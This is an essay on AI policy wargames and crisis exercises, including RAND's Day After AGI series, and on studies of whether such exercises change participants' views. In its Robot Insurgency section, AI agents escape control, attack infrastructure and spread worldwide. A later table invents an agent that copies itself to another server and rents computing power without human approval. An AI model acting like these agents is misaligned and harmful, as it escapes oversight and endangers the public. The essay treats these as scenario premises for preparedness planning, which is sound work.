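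A model can also play one side against people. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, describes an AI that played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. It put coherent and realistic pressure on them, but NSI found it weak at representing leaders' psychology and the friction inside institutions. Those two factors would decide a 6–4 vote like the one in AI 2027. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical and thinks even a model that copied human decision-making would not capture how strange people are.

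Running more games reduces random error but not bias in how the models play. If half of all games end in a treaty, 20 games measure that rate to within about 22 percentage points and 400 games to within about 5. If the models never back down in situations where people would, more games won't correct the result. A small simulation of the AI race, *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, found that news of a safety breakthrough encouraged models to be open and news of nationalisation encouraged them to hoard resources. Its games lasted only three turns, and nobody has shown that human players would respond the same way.

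Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. A more modest use of the models is to test a game's rules. An organiser could have them play a draft 200 times with secret actions and 200 times without. If stability collapses in all 400 games, the stability rule probably needs work before people play.

### Setting up the game

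Teams of two or three work well, and most Intelligence Rising games used them. Teammates have to persuade each other aloud, so a note-taker can record their reasons, whereas a lone player can act without explaining anything. Much larger games are possible but harder to run well. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, a three-round game for about 40 people, as very interesting but too lightweight.

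It is difficult to make a game much shorter. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated game takes about three hours. But one player who tried a 90-minute AI game felt they had learned about as much as from an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours. Playing in person helps because people in online games tend to get distracted and answer their email.

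Most players have some idea of what an American president wants, but few know what the head of an AI laboratory does. For their early games, Avin and colleagues sometimes met each player for 15–30 minutes beforehand, and later wrote sheets describing each organisation and character. A one-page sheet is usually enough if it covers what the actor wants, what it can do alone and whose permission it needs for the rest. It should also cover what might persuade the actor to accept a deal, because players tend to be stubborn by default.

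Avin and colleagues also have a good rule for keeping play realistic without making it dull. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10% chance of doing. If everyone always does the most likely thing, the game leaves out the surprises that are common in real politics.

### Deciding what happens

Adjudication can be very simple. Hobby Games Recce (2024) quotes Major Tom Mouat on matrix games, in which a player says what happens and why, an umpire decides how likely it is, and someone rolls a die. Suppose the Chinese team says that American chip companies will defeat new export controls because the controls would reduce their sales and they have friends in Congress. The American team replies that the same companies failed last year. The umpire sets the chance at 40% and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on one to four, the companies defeat the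 controls.

The umpire should write down the odds and the reason for them before rolling. After several games, the organiser can compare the rulings. If the average treaty got a 30% chance and the average cyberattack got 70%, the umpire has strongly influenced how the games end. A second umpire with different politics can also use the notes to set odds for the same actions, without knowing how they turned out.

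Some games don't use dice. In Contrary Research's simulation, set in a world inspired by AI 2027, an AI game master reads every team's decisions and narrates the result, with "no luck" involved. This is quick and can handle any action, but players can't easily tell why a plan failed. Matlin counts opaque adjudication among the main dangers of using language models, along with rulings that themselves escalate the conflict. If a model adjudicates, it should give odds and reasons that a person can overrule, and dice should still decide the outcome.

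### Replaying and swapping roles

A group with an afternoon left can replay part of the game to see what else might have happened. The facilitator photographs the game board and scores before each big decision, then returns to one of those points and changes one thing. For example, the company's directors might wait six weeks instead of deploying its model, and the group could play the last two turns again.

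Players who replay a game already know one another's secrets, so the replay is not a clean experiment. The facilitator can redraw the hidden facts, such as the AI's goals, or bring in people who haven't seen the first ending. Redrawing makes the second game fairer, but it changes the hidden facts as well as whatever the replay was meant to test, so it suits teaching better than research.

Swapping roles helps show whether a decision came from the player or the position. If Maria races ahead as the American company and Tom does the same after taking over from her, the company's situation probably pushes players to race. If Tom stops to test the model instead, the organiser should be slow to draw conclusions about companies from Maria's game. A swap also quickly reveals a bad briefing, because the second player will ask why the briefing leaves out something the first player already knew.

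### The debrief

The debrief should take at least half an hour, and the organiser should keep that time free even if the game overruns. In Avin and colleagues' version, the facilitator reveals everything that was hidden. Players then judge how well they served their role's goals, say what surprised them and record any rulings they disagree with. Facilitators of such games also tell players about the game's known biases, such as deliberately fast AI progress, so that players don't mistake the dates for a forecast.

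The most useful question to ask players after the game is which decision would have changed the ending. They should answer in writing before anyone speaks, or the most confident person will decide the answer for everyone. A good answer includes the actor, the turn, the alternative and what the actor would have needed to know, such as "In turn two, the American government should have offered inspections before the chip ban, but it didn't know that China would accept them." The person who played China can then say whether China would have accepted them.

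Players tend to pick something dramatic from the last turn to explain the outcome, so the facilitator should ask again about each earlier turn. If several players blame the final die roll, the facilitator can roll it twenty more times in front of them, count the good endings, and ask what anyone could have done in turn two to improve the odds.

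## Crisis exercises that begin after something has gone wrong

Players of Intelligence Rising have several turns to avoid a disaster. RAND runs a shorter exercise, Day After AGI, in which the crisis has already started and participants must decide how to respond.

### How a Day After exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet members and other senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its current head. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

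In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis. Participants ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, they get another briefing, usually with worse news, and repeat the process. A note-taker records what the group tried to find out, which capabilities it lacked, and which plans it wished somebody had written beforehand. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report.

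The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months after the date of the exercise, in a world otherwise much like the present. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can easily repeat the exercise with different kinds of people. The short format limits how deep the discussion can go, since 14 people sharing two hours would have less than nine minutes each even without any briefings.

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s for nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force, all of which began with somebody using a nuclear weapon. More than 200 officials, congressional staff, officers, journalists and researchers took part. In 1995 RAND used the same method to study attacks on computer networks.

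### The Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. When the scenario begins, a cyberattack has already hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups spent much of the first turn on that question, because the best response to one culprit would rule out the best response to another. If China had done it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted the United States to mobilise to deter a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Participants found some steps that made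 sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

The groups asked for many things the government did not have. All four wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but doubted that officials could do it, partly because private companies own most of the machines and some come from abroad. All four also wanted backups for essential services, a private channel to China that the two governments would have set up before the crisis, and ways to attack the agents. Their ideas for an attack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic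 pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone network, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. Participants also wanted to understand the agents' motives well enough to communicate with them.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on a message. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

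Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage, so the country would have to prepare in advance. That conclusion depends heavily on how far RAND let the agents spread. If the agents had reached only three data centres, the same people might have been satisfied with existing emergency powers. RAND plans to give some future groups the capabilities that these groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing the results would help show which capabilities improve the response and which only reassure participants.

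### Three scenarios compared

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) cover two other crises.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What participants wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | To identify the attacker quickly, and to have a response plan ready |
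| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; an American company then says it has AGI and asks for government support | To check technical claims, and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 participants | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to get similar weapons | To detect outbreaks early |

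In all three exercises, participants wanted to establish the facts faster than the government now can. This need is plausible, but the format also encourages participants to identify it. RAND gives them an ambiguous crisis and tells its note-takers to look for uncertainties and missing capabilities, so almost any group will produce a list of both.

The disagreements are more informative. In Two Moonshots, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Better intelligence about the Chinese programme might not have resolved this disagreement, because they ranked the dangers differently. They also disagreed about how much time they had, because they meant different things by AGI.

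In Viral Uplift, participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Restricting a model could prevent the next virus, while early detection only limits the damage after a virus starts spreading.

Girven, who works on the series at RAND, gave the last exact total in October 2025, reporting 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about 13 players. RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

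### What four runs can establish

Suppose no group in four runs recommends closing the stock exchanges. It would be easy to conclude that officials would not consider it. But if a share *p* of similar groups would recommend it, the chance that four independent groups all fail to do so is (1 − *p*)⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

If none of four groups chooses an option, up to about 53% of similar groups might still choose it. That bound falls to 39% if no group chooses it in six runs, and to 26% in ten. The same arithmetic applies when every group raises an option. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a channel to China, which is consistent with as few as 47% of similar groups wanting one. Two of the four discussed the public's reaction, which gives a 95% range of about 7% to 93%.

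The 119 people in Viral Uplift count as only ten observations of group decisions, because people in the same room influence each other. Pooling the whole series does not help much with any one crisis either, since the 52 runs are spread across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each.

These figures also hold only if the groups are alike, and in Robot Insurgency they were not. The fourth group had 11 participants, all current or former government officials. The third had 12, including nine junior analysts and only one person who had worked in government. Across all four runs, officials made up 17 of the 50 participants. The large number of analysts may help explain why the groups asked for so much analysis. RAND also adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between runs, so a later group may have chosen differently because its options had changed.

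More runs would reduce the sampling error, but they would not show how likely the crisis is, because RAND wrote the uncontrolled AI agents into the story that all four groups were given. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### Why RAND starts with the crisis

Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop in response to crises and incidents, in which case officials should at least prepare for them. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), an essay republished by RAND, adds that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look urgent in hindsight. An exercise lets officials examine such ideas before they need them.

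The argument doesn't justify waiting, because RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. But the argument rests on a forecast about politics that could be partly self-fulfilling, like Senator Blumenthal's forecast about a pause.

There is also a more basic objection. The harm has happened before anyone speaks, so participants can choose a response to it but can't prevent it. This makes prevention look less valuable than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack next year that would do $100 billion of damage. Stricter controls at AI companies would halve the chance, and a good emergency plan would cut the damage by 40%. The expected savings, seen from today, are:

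controls: (10% − 5%) × $100 billion = $5 billion

emergency plan: 10% × $40 billion = $4 billion

The controls are slightly more valuable, but in the exercise the attack is certain, so the plan saves $40 billion and the controls save nothing. Participants could reason well about the crisis and still leave with the wrong priorities for next year's budget.

Participants do sometimes think about prevention, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. RAND asks the Robot Insurgency groups how to prevent *further* attacks. In the 1993 study, people who had just dealt with a simulated nuclear strike proposed security guarantees for countries tempted to build a bomb, and even the "virtual abolition" of nuclear weapons. But a third proposal was to accept "the inevitability of proliferation" and try to make a world with more nuclear powers stable.

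The roles also push the discussion towards response. A secretary of defence can move ships and a secretary of state can call Beijing, but a company probably made the decision to let AI agents act without supervision, and the Principals Committee doesn't include anyone who runs a company.

Starting from a crisis may also affect how serious people think the problem is. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) ran six exercises about network attacks and reported in *Strategic Information Warfare* that participants almost always came to see the problem as more serious as the exercise went on. So did the researchers, who attributed this to finding hard problems with no concrete solutions. That is a good reason to worry more, but people also tend to think an event more likely after imagining it, and the exercises had no comparison group that spent the same time studying network security without a crisis.

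### A final round before the crisis

An organiser can correct much of this by adding a final round that returns to earlier decisions. In the final round of the original Day After games, participants went back to the present and asked what the government could do before the crisis. The round is optional in the AGI series. Smith and colleagues write that teams work backwards to prevention or mitigation in "some iterations", and mention two Robot Insurgency exercises that did so.

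Those two groups discussed requiring shutdown switches in networked products, and raised worries about security and civil rights. A switch has to be installed before the crisis, but it is useful mainly once the agents are loose. Every run also ends with participants reassessing their first decisions. This is good practice, but in Robot Insurgency those decisions came only one week earlier, after people in Los Angeles had already died.

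A round on prevention needs earlier dates and people with the power to act on them. For Robot Insurgency, an organiser might invent these decisions:

| Time before the attack | Decision | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | A company lets its agents rent computing power without human approval | The board, or an insurer that refuses to cover it |
| Four months | Testers find that an agent has copied itself to another server, and managers record it as a minor fault | The head of safety, or a regulator with a right to see the record |
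| Three weeks | Two power companies postpone a security update | Their engineers, or the energy regulator |

Participants should judge each decision using only what people knew on that date. Otherwise, they will use hindsight and simply ban whatever caused the attack. They should also state the downsides of each alternative and estimate the chance of the attack with and without it. If changing the board's decision lowers the estimate from 10% to 4%, and changing the power companies' decision lowers it only to 9%, the group knows to concentrate on the board's decision.

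*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests some steps that people outside government could take under existing law. AI developers could give staff a formal route for reporting dangers to senior managers, and large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. The report draws on five RAND tabletop exercises and on interviews and earlier research. An organiser could run a short round of this kind in forty minutes by cutting each crisis turn to about half an hour.

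### AI companies rehearse a public revolt

Curi (2026) reported in the October 2026 Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They expect it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

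The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then move fast to shut down AI. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because Congress may not understand the technology well enough, slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone can already download powerful open models. The companies mainly try to educate members of Congress. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster.

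These rehearsals take more as given than RAND's exercises do. They assume that the catastrophe has happened, that no new law came before it, and that the problem is to manage the public's anger. An executive could go through the whole exercise without asking whether the company should have delayed a model. Other staff may be working on prevention, but these rehearsals prepare the company for the reaction to a disaster. A bank's customers would benefit much more from preparation for the disaster itself.

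Curi writes that many leading AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". It did not say whether a public revolt was one of them, and Anthropic declined to comment. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) retold the story the same day. Its headline repeated the claim that insiders consider the event inevitable, but replaced "major incident" with "catastrophic" event.

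Belief in inevitability is especially odd among people who run AI companies, because they decide when to release a model and how closely to supervise it. They could make the exercise more useful by starting its scenario a month earlier, when a safety team is asking for a delay, and by inviting a bank and a hospital to play themselves. They could also publish the rules and results.

### A day after good news

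An exercise could also begin with a sudden benefit, and RAND has come close to this. RAND (2025) published the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop with the Long Run Institute, where participants used backcasting and history to explore hopeful outcomes from AI. In *The Men and Women of Project Firestar*, Egel, Scott and Vermeer (2026) write as a fictional analyst in 2050, looking back on how the United States trained the workforce to settle Saturn's moon Titan. Both start from a success and trace how people achieved it, whereas participants in a day-after exercise would decide what to do with a success that has just arrived.

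In Two Moonshots, RAND presents the news that a company may have AGI as a crisis of national or economic security, and participants mostly discuss it that way. It could have been an exercise about a benefit, since a company that really had AGI might do a great deal of good. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, similarly asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. Mitre was concerned with cyberattack and defence, but the same announcement could open an exercise about a benefit.

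Suppose the company offers the government 60 days' free use of the model to repair software in public services. The group includes the health and energy secretaries, a hospital manager, the head of a small water company and a programmers' union. In the first turn, they decide whose software comes first, who tests the repairs and who pays if a repair breaks something. By the second turn, on day 35, computer failures in large hospitals have fallen by half, but small hospitals lack the staff to install the repairs. Three other countries have also asked for access, and the group can't help everyone in the 25 days left.

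This version also needs a final round, because its participants start after the benefit has arrived, just as RAND's start after the harm. They could go back a year and ask what would have let the small hospitals take part, such as a shared team of engineers. The organiser can then compare their requests with those from a crisis exercise. Staff who can test an unfamiliar AI system within days would be useful in both cases, so a government could pay for them without knowing whether to expect a crisis or a benefit.

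## Measuring whether an exercise changes participants' views

After an exercise, organisers often survey participants on whether they enjoyed it and learned something, and the answers are usually favourable. In *ClimarisQ*, Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 volunteers who had played a climate game that the researchers had designed themselves. The average ratings were 4.3 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.4 for scientific content. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure learning from this survey because they asked no questions before play and had no comparison group. Most respondents said the game had not substantially changed their everyday lives.

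Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the AI race, is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. In a 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues cited a forthcoming evaluation of the players by Mani and colleagues. The journal version, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, still described such evaluations as forthcoming in February 2025, and none seems to have appeared since. The published evidence so far consists of facilitators' recollections of 43 games, which don't show whether players changed their minds.

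### Separating the exercise from everything else

Organisers should ask participants the same questions before and after the exercise. They also need a comparison group, because people may change their answers for other reasons, such as the facts in the handout or that week's news. The comparison group should spend about as long reading a briefing that contains the same facts. Organisers should assign people to the two groups at random, because those who choose to play probably differ from those who choose to read.

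Volunteers accept a lottery more easily if everybody gets to play eventually. An organiser with 80 volunteers could draw 40 names to play in March and give the other 40 the briefing in the same week. Both groups would answer the questions again in July, and the readers would then get their turn. Suppose the average estimates of the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 came out like this (the figures are invented):

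| | Before | The next day | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the game | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Read the briefing | 20% | 28% | 23% |

The effect of playing, over and above reading, is the difference between the two changes:

next day: (35 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 7 points

four months later: (24 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 1 point

An organiser who measured only the players, and only on the day of the exercise, would report a rise of 15 points. More than half of that rise came from information that a document could have supplied much more cheaply, and almost all of the rest had disappeared by July.

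Participants may also give the answers they think the facilitator wants. They are less likely to do this if they use code numbers instead of names and someone other than the facilitator collects the forms.

In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with methods that organisers could borrow. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, and another how it can make them more productive. The third covers the Coase theorem, an economics idea unrelated to AI, to show how people answer after watching any economics lesson. The researchers planned to check that viewers had understood the video and to score their expectations about jobs separately from their views on regulating AI. They would also record whether people opted in to training in new skills, so that they measured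 behaviour as well as opinions. After an AI crisis exercise, an organiser could similarly count how many officials ask for a copy of their department's emergency plan. The registration contains no results yet.

### What to ask

The questionnaire should measure participants' knowledge, probability estimates, perceived control, policy preferences and confidence separately, because an exercise can raise one and lower another. These sample questions suit an exercise about inspecting AI companies.

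| Measure | Sample question | How an organiser could misread the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Which of these four powers do inspectors have today?" | Players may have learned the rules of the game, not the law |
| Probability | "What is the chance that, by the end of 2030, a company loses control of an AI model and the damage exceeds $1 billion?" | A higher estimate may be less accurate |
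| Perceived control | "What would that chance be if the inspection bill passed by one vote? What if it failed by one vote?" | A wide gap may be wishful thinking |
| Policy preference | "Should inspectors be able to hold back a new model for six weeks, if useful medical software also arrived six weeks later?" (1 to 7) | Without the cost, nearly everyone may agree |
| Confidence | "How long a task, in hours of skilled work, will the best public model complete half the time next June? Give a low and a high figure that you are 80% sure will contain the answer." | A narrow range is better only if the answer falls inside it |

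The two-part question on perceived control measures what a person thinks Congress can do, but someone who thinks Congress can do a lot may still feel powerless. The organiser can also ask participants, "What could you do in your own job in the next year that would change this chance?" At the follow-up, the organiser can ask whether they did it.

### How many people an evaluation needs

Researchers usually express effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Under the formula used earlier for the test of inevitability wording, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Players in the same game influence one another, so a study of a game needs more people. If *m* people play together and the correlation between their answers is *r*, the organiser must multiply the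 number of players by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten players per game and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the organiser needs about 119 players, or twelve games.

If players' answers before and after the game have a correlation of 0.7, taking the earlier answers into account roughly halves the number of players needed, to about 61 players or six games. RAND, which says it has run hundreds of its Day After simulations, could easily run that many.

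A single workshop is too small to show whether an exercise changes participants' views. With 12 participants whose changes typically differ from the average change by 20 points, the margin of error on that average is about 13 points either way. The organiser of a single workshop should still ask the questions before and after, and report how each person's answers changed, without claiming to have measured an effect. If several organisers used the same questionnaire, they could combine their results.

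### A climate role-play with 2,042 participants

The large study closest in form to an AI game is about climate change. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) assessed World Climate, a game in which participants play six delegations at United Nations climate talks. They pledge to cut emissions, a computer model calculates how much the planet would warm, and they negotiate again. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fall short.

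The study covered 39 sessions in eight countries, each lasting 1.5 to 3 hours. The share of participants who identified human activity as the cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%, and the share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%. Feelings of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations, intention to act by 0.28 and hope by 0.20. Of these measures, the hope scale comes closest to perceived control, because it covered whether people felt empowered or discouraged as well as hopeful or hopeless. Urgency and hope rose together, which is encouraging because organisers often worry that a frightening simulation will leave people fatalistic.

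People whose urgency or hope rose more also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link with willingness. About 44% of the sample had to take part for an unrelated course, and their gains were similar to those of the other participants, which suggests that the game did not work only on enthusiasts.

But the study had no comparison group, and the second questionnaire came within days, so it cannot show whether the game works better than a lecture or whether its effects last. Only 42% of participants provided a usable pair of questionnaires. The first questionnaire may also have primed people to notice certain things during the game, so Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest leaving it out for a randomly chosen group.

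A comparison group would also help explain why some participants gained more than others. The third of participants who began with the least hope gained 0.61 standard deviations, while the most hopeful third declined slightly. The researchers point out that people who start near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Another likely cause is regression to the mean. Someone who feels unusually gloomy when answering the first questionnaire will probably feel closer to normal by the next one, even without playing a game.

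World Climate's computer model closely reproduces climate records since 1850, so players who learn from it are learning climate science. Nobody has a comparable model of the AI race, so players of an AI game may instead learn the designers' assumptions and feel just as sure of them.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute presentation, talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

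In two surveys, participants estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because participants chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved up by one range. If the people who didn't complete both surveys had not changed their minds, the average rise for the whole audience would have been about 3 percentage points.

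Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

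This evidence is weak. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers gave the talk. The audience's initial answers were also far above the 5% median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterward, 96% agreed.

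The event is a better guide to how an expert's opening briefing might affect players before a game than to the effects of a scenario exercise, since nobody played a role, made a decision or compared several futures. The survey could also have measured perceived control with one more question. Respondents estimated the risk if companies proceed largely unimpeded, but not the risk under an international agreement.

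### Different dates for the loss of jobs

Changing the date in an AI scenario may have little effect on what readers want governments to do, though scenario writers often argue about dates. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment on 2,440 American adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group got no date.

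Together, the three messages made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Nearer dates did not generally cause more concern. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

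This study's random assignment and large sample make it much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, but it resembles an exercise even less. Participants read a short passage with no characters, branch points or decisions. Menon and Zhang tested one element of a scenario, the date, and measured its effect once. People who have since seen AI do parts of their job might also respond differently.

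### Writing a story about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a written scenario. Each participant gives details of their life, which the system uses to begin a story in which a policy problem affects them. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, with short AI suggestions that they can accept or ignore.

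The first experiment had 1,007 American participants and used a story about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The second had 894 participants and used a story about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write such a story, read an expert's story on the same subject, or use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote such a story scored, in standard deviations.

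| | Than readers of an expert's story | Than writers on an unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means the average writer scored higher than about 71% of the readers, and an effect of 0.16 means higher than about 56%. So the stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but changed policy attitudes far more in the satellite experiment.

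Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had settled views about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Compared with reading the expert's story, the effect on attitudes was 0.32 among people who knew little about science funding and close to zero among the rest. But the two experiments also used different questions. One of the two attitude questions in the first experiment was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about a future delay gives people little reason to change their answer. The second experiment used seven questions, including whether people would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security.

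If the researchers are right, an exercise on a much-discussed question, such as whether AI will take jobs, should change fewer policy views than one on an obscure question, such as who may inspect a data centre.

Scenario writers can also learn from participants' criticisms. In the first experiment, about 13% of the substantive criticisms came from people who focused on their own predicament and thought less about science funding as a policy. In the second, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, or "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

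The method resembles reading one vivid scenario with the reader as the main character. It has no rival players or alternative futures. Both stories were about something going wrong, and neither was about AI policy. Participants gave all their answers straight after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

### Experts who work through several scenarios

Companies have used scenario planning for half a century, but researchers have rarely tested it well. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a literature full of apparent success stories that provide extremely weak evidence.

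An exception is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014). They studied one-day workshops at a state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency, where experts judged investments such as roads and railways over the next 30 years. Each expert first worked through one randomly assigned scenario and then saw the others. An AI inspectorate might use a scenario set in a similar way, although these workshops were about freight.

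At the port, experts' average confidence in their recommendations was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% afterwards, but they had changed about 70% of their individual judgements, revising either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Reporting only averages can hide such changes.

Experts also leaned towards whatever suited the scenario they had been given. Among the judgements that changed after one scenario, 63% of those about investments that looked useful in it became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that looked wasteful became less favourable. This pattern is partly circular, because the same experts decided by vote which investments counted as useful. Still, it suggests that people who spend a day on a single AI catastrophe will come away favouring whatever would have helped in it. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely to change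 their judgements as the others.

At the federal agency, experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. After they saw several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. The agencies wanted every expert's advice, so none of the workshops had a control group. A day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

Phadnis and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group in their forecasts for the next five decades.

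*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most favourable experiment. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the framing bias, people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves. People who have just worked hard on a decision may well think it a good one.

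### Alarm, confidence and better judgement

A participant who raises their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 30% has improved it only if 30% is closer to the truth. None of these studies checked that. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could also use their system to make a manufactured risk feel personal, so a risk feeling close isn't evidence that it is real. Messages of fear and hope can change support for a policy whether or not the policy would work, and a participant can become calmer without learning anything.

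Participants' confidence is just as poor a guide. At Harvard, after about an hour with one main speaker, confidence rose most among people who had known little about AI risk, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign that people felt greater clarity. That may be right, but a good speaker with the opposite view could probably have made the same people equally sure that AI is safe.

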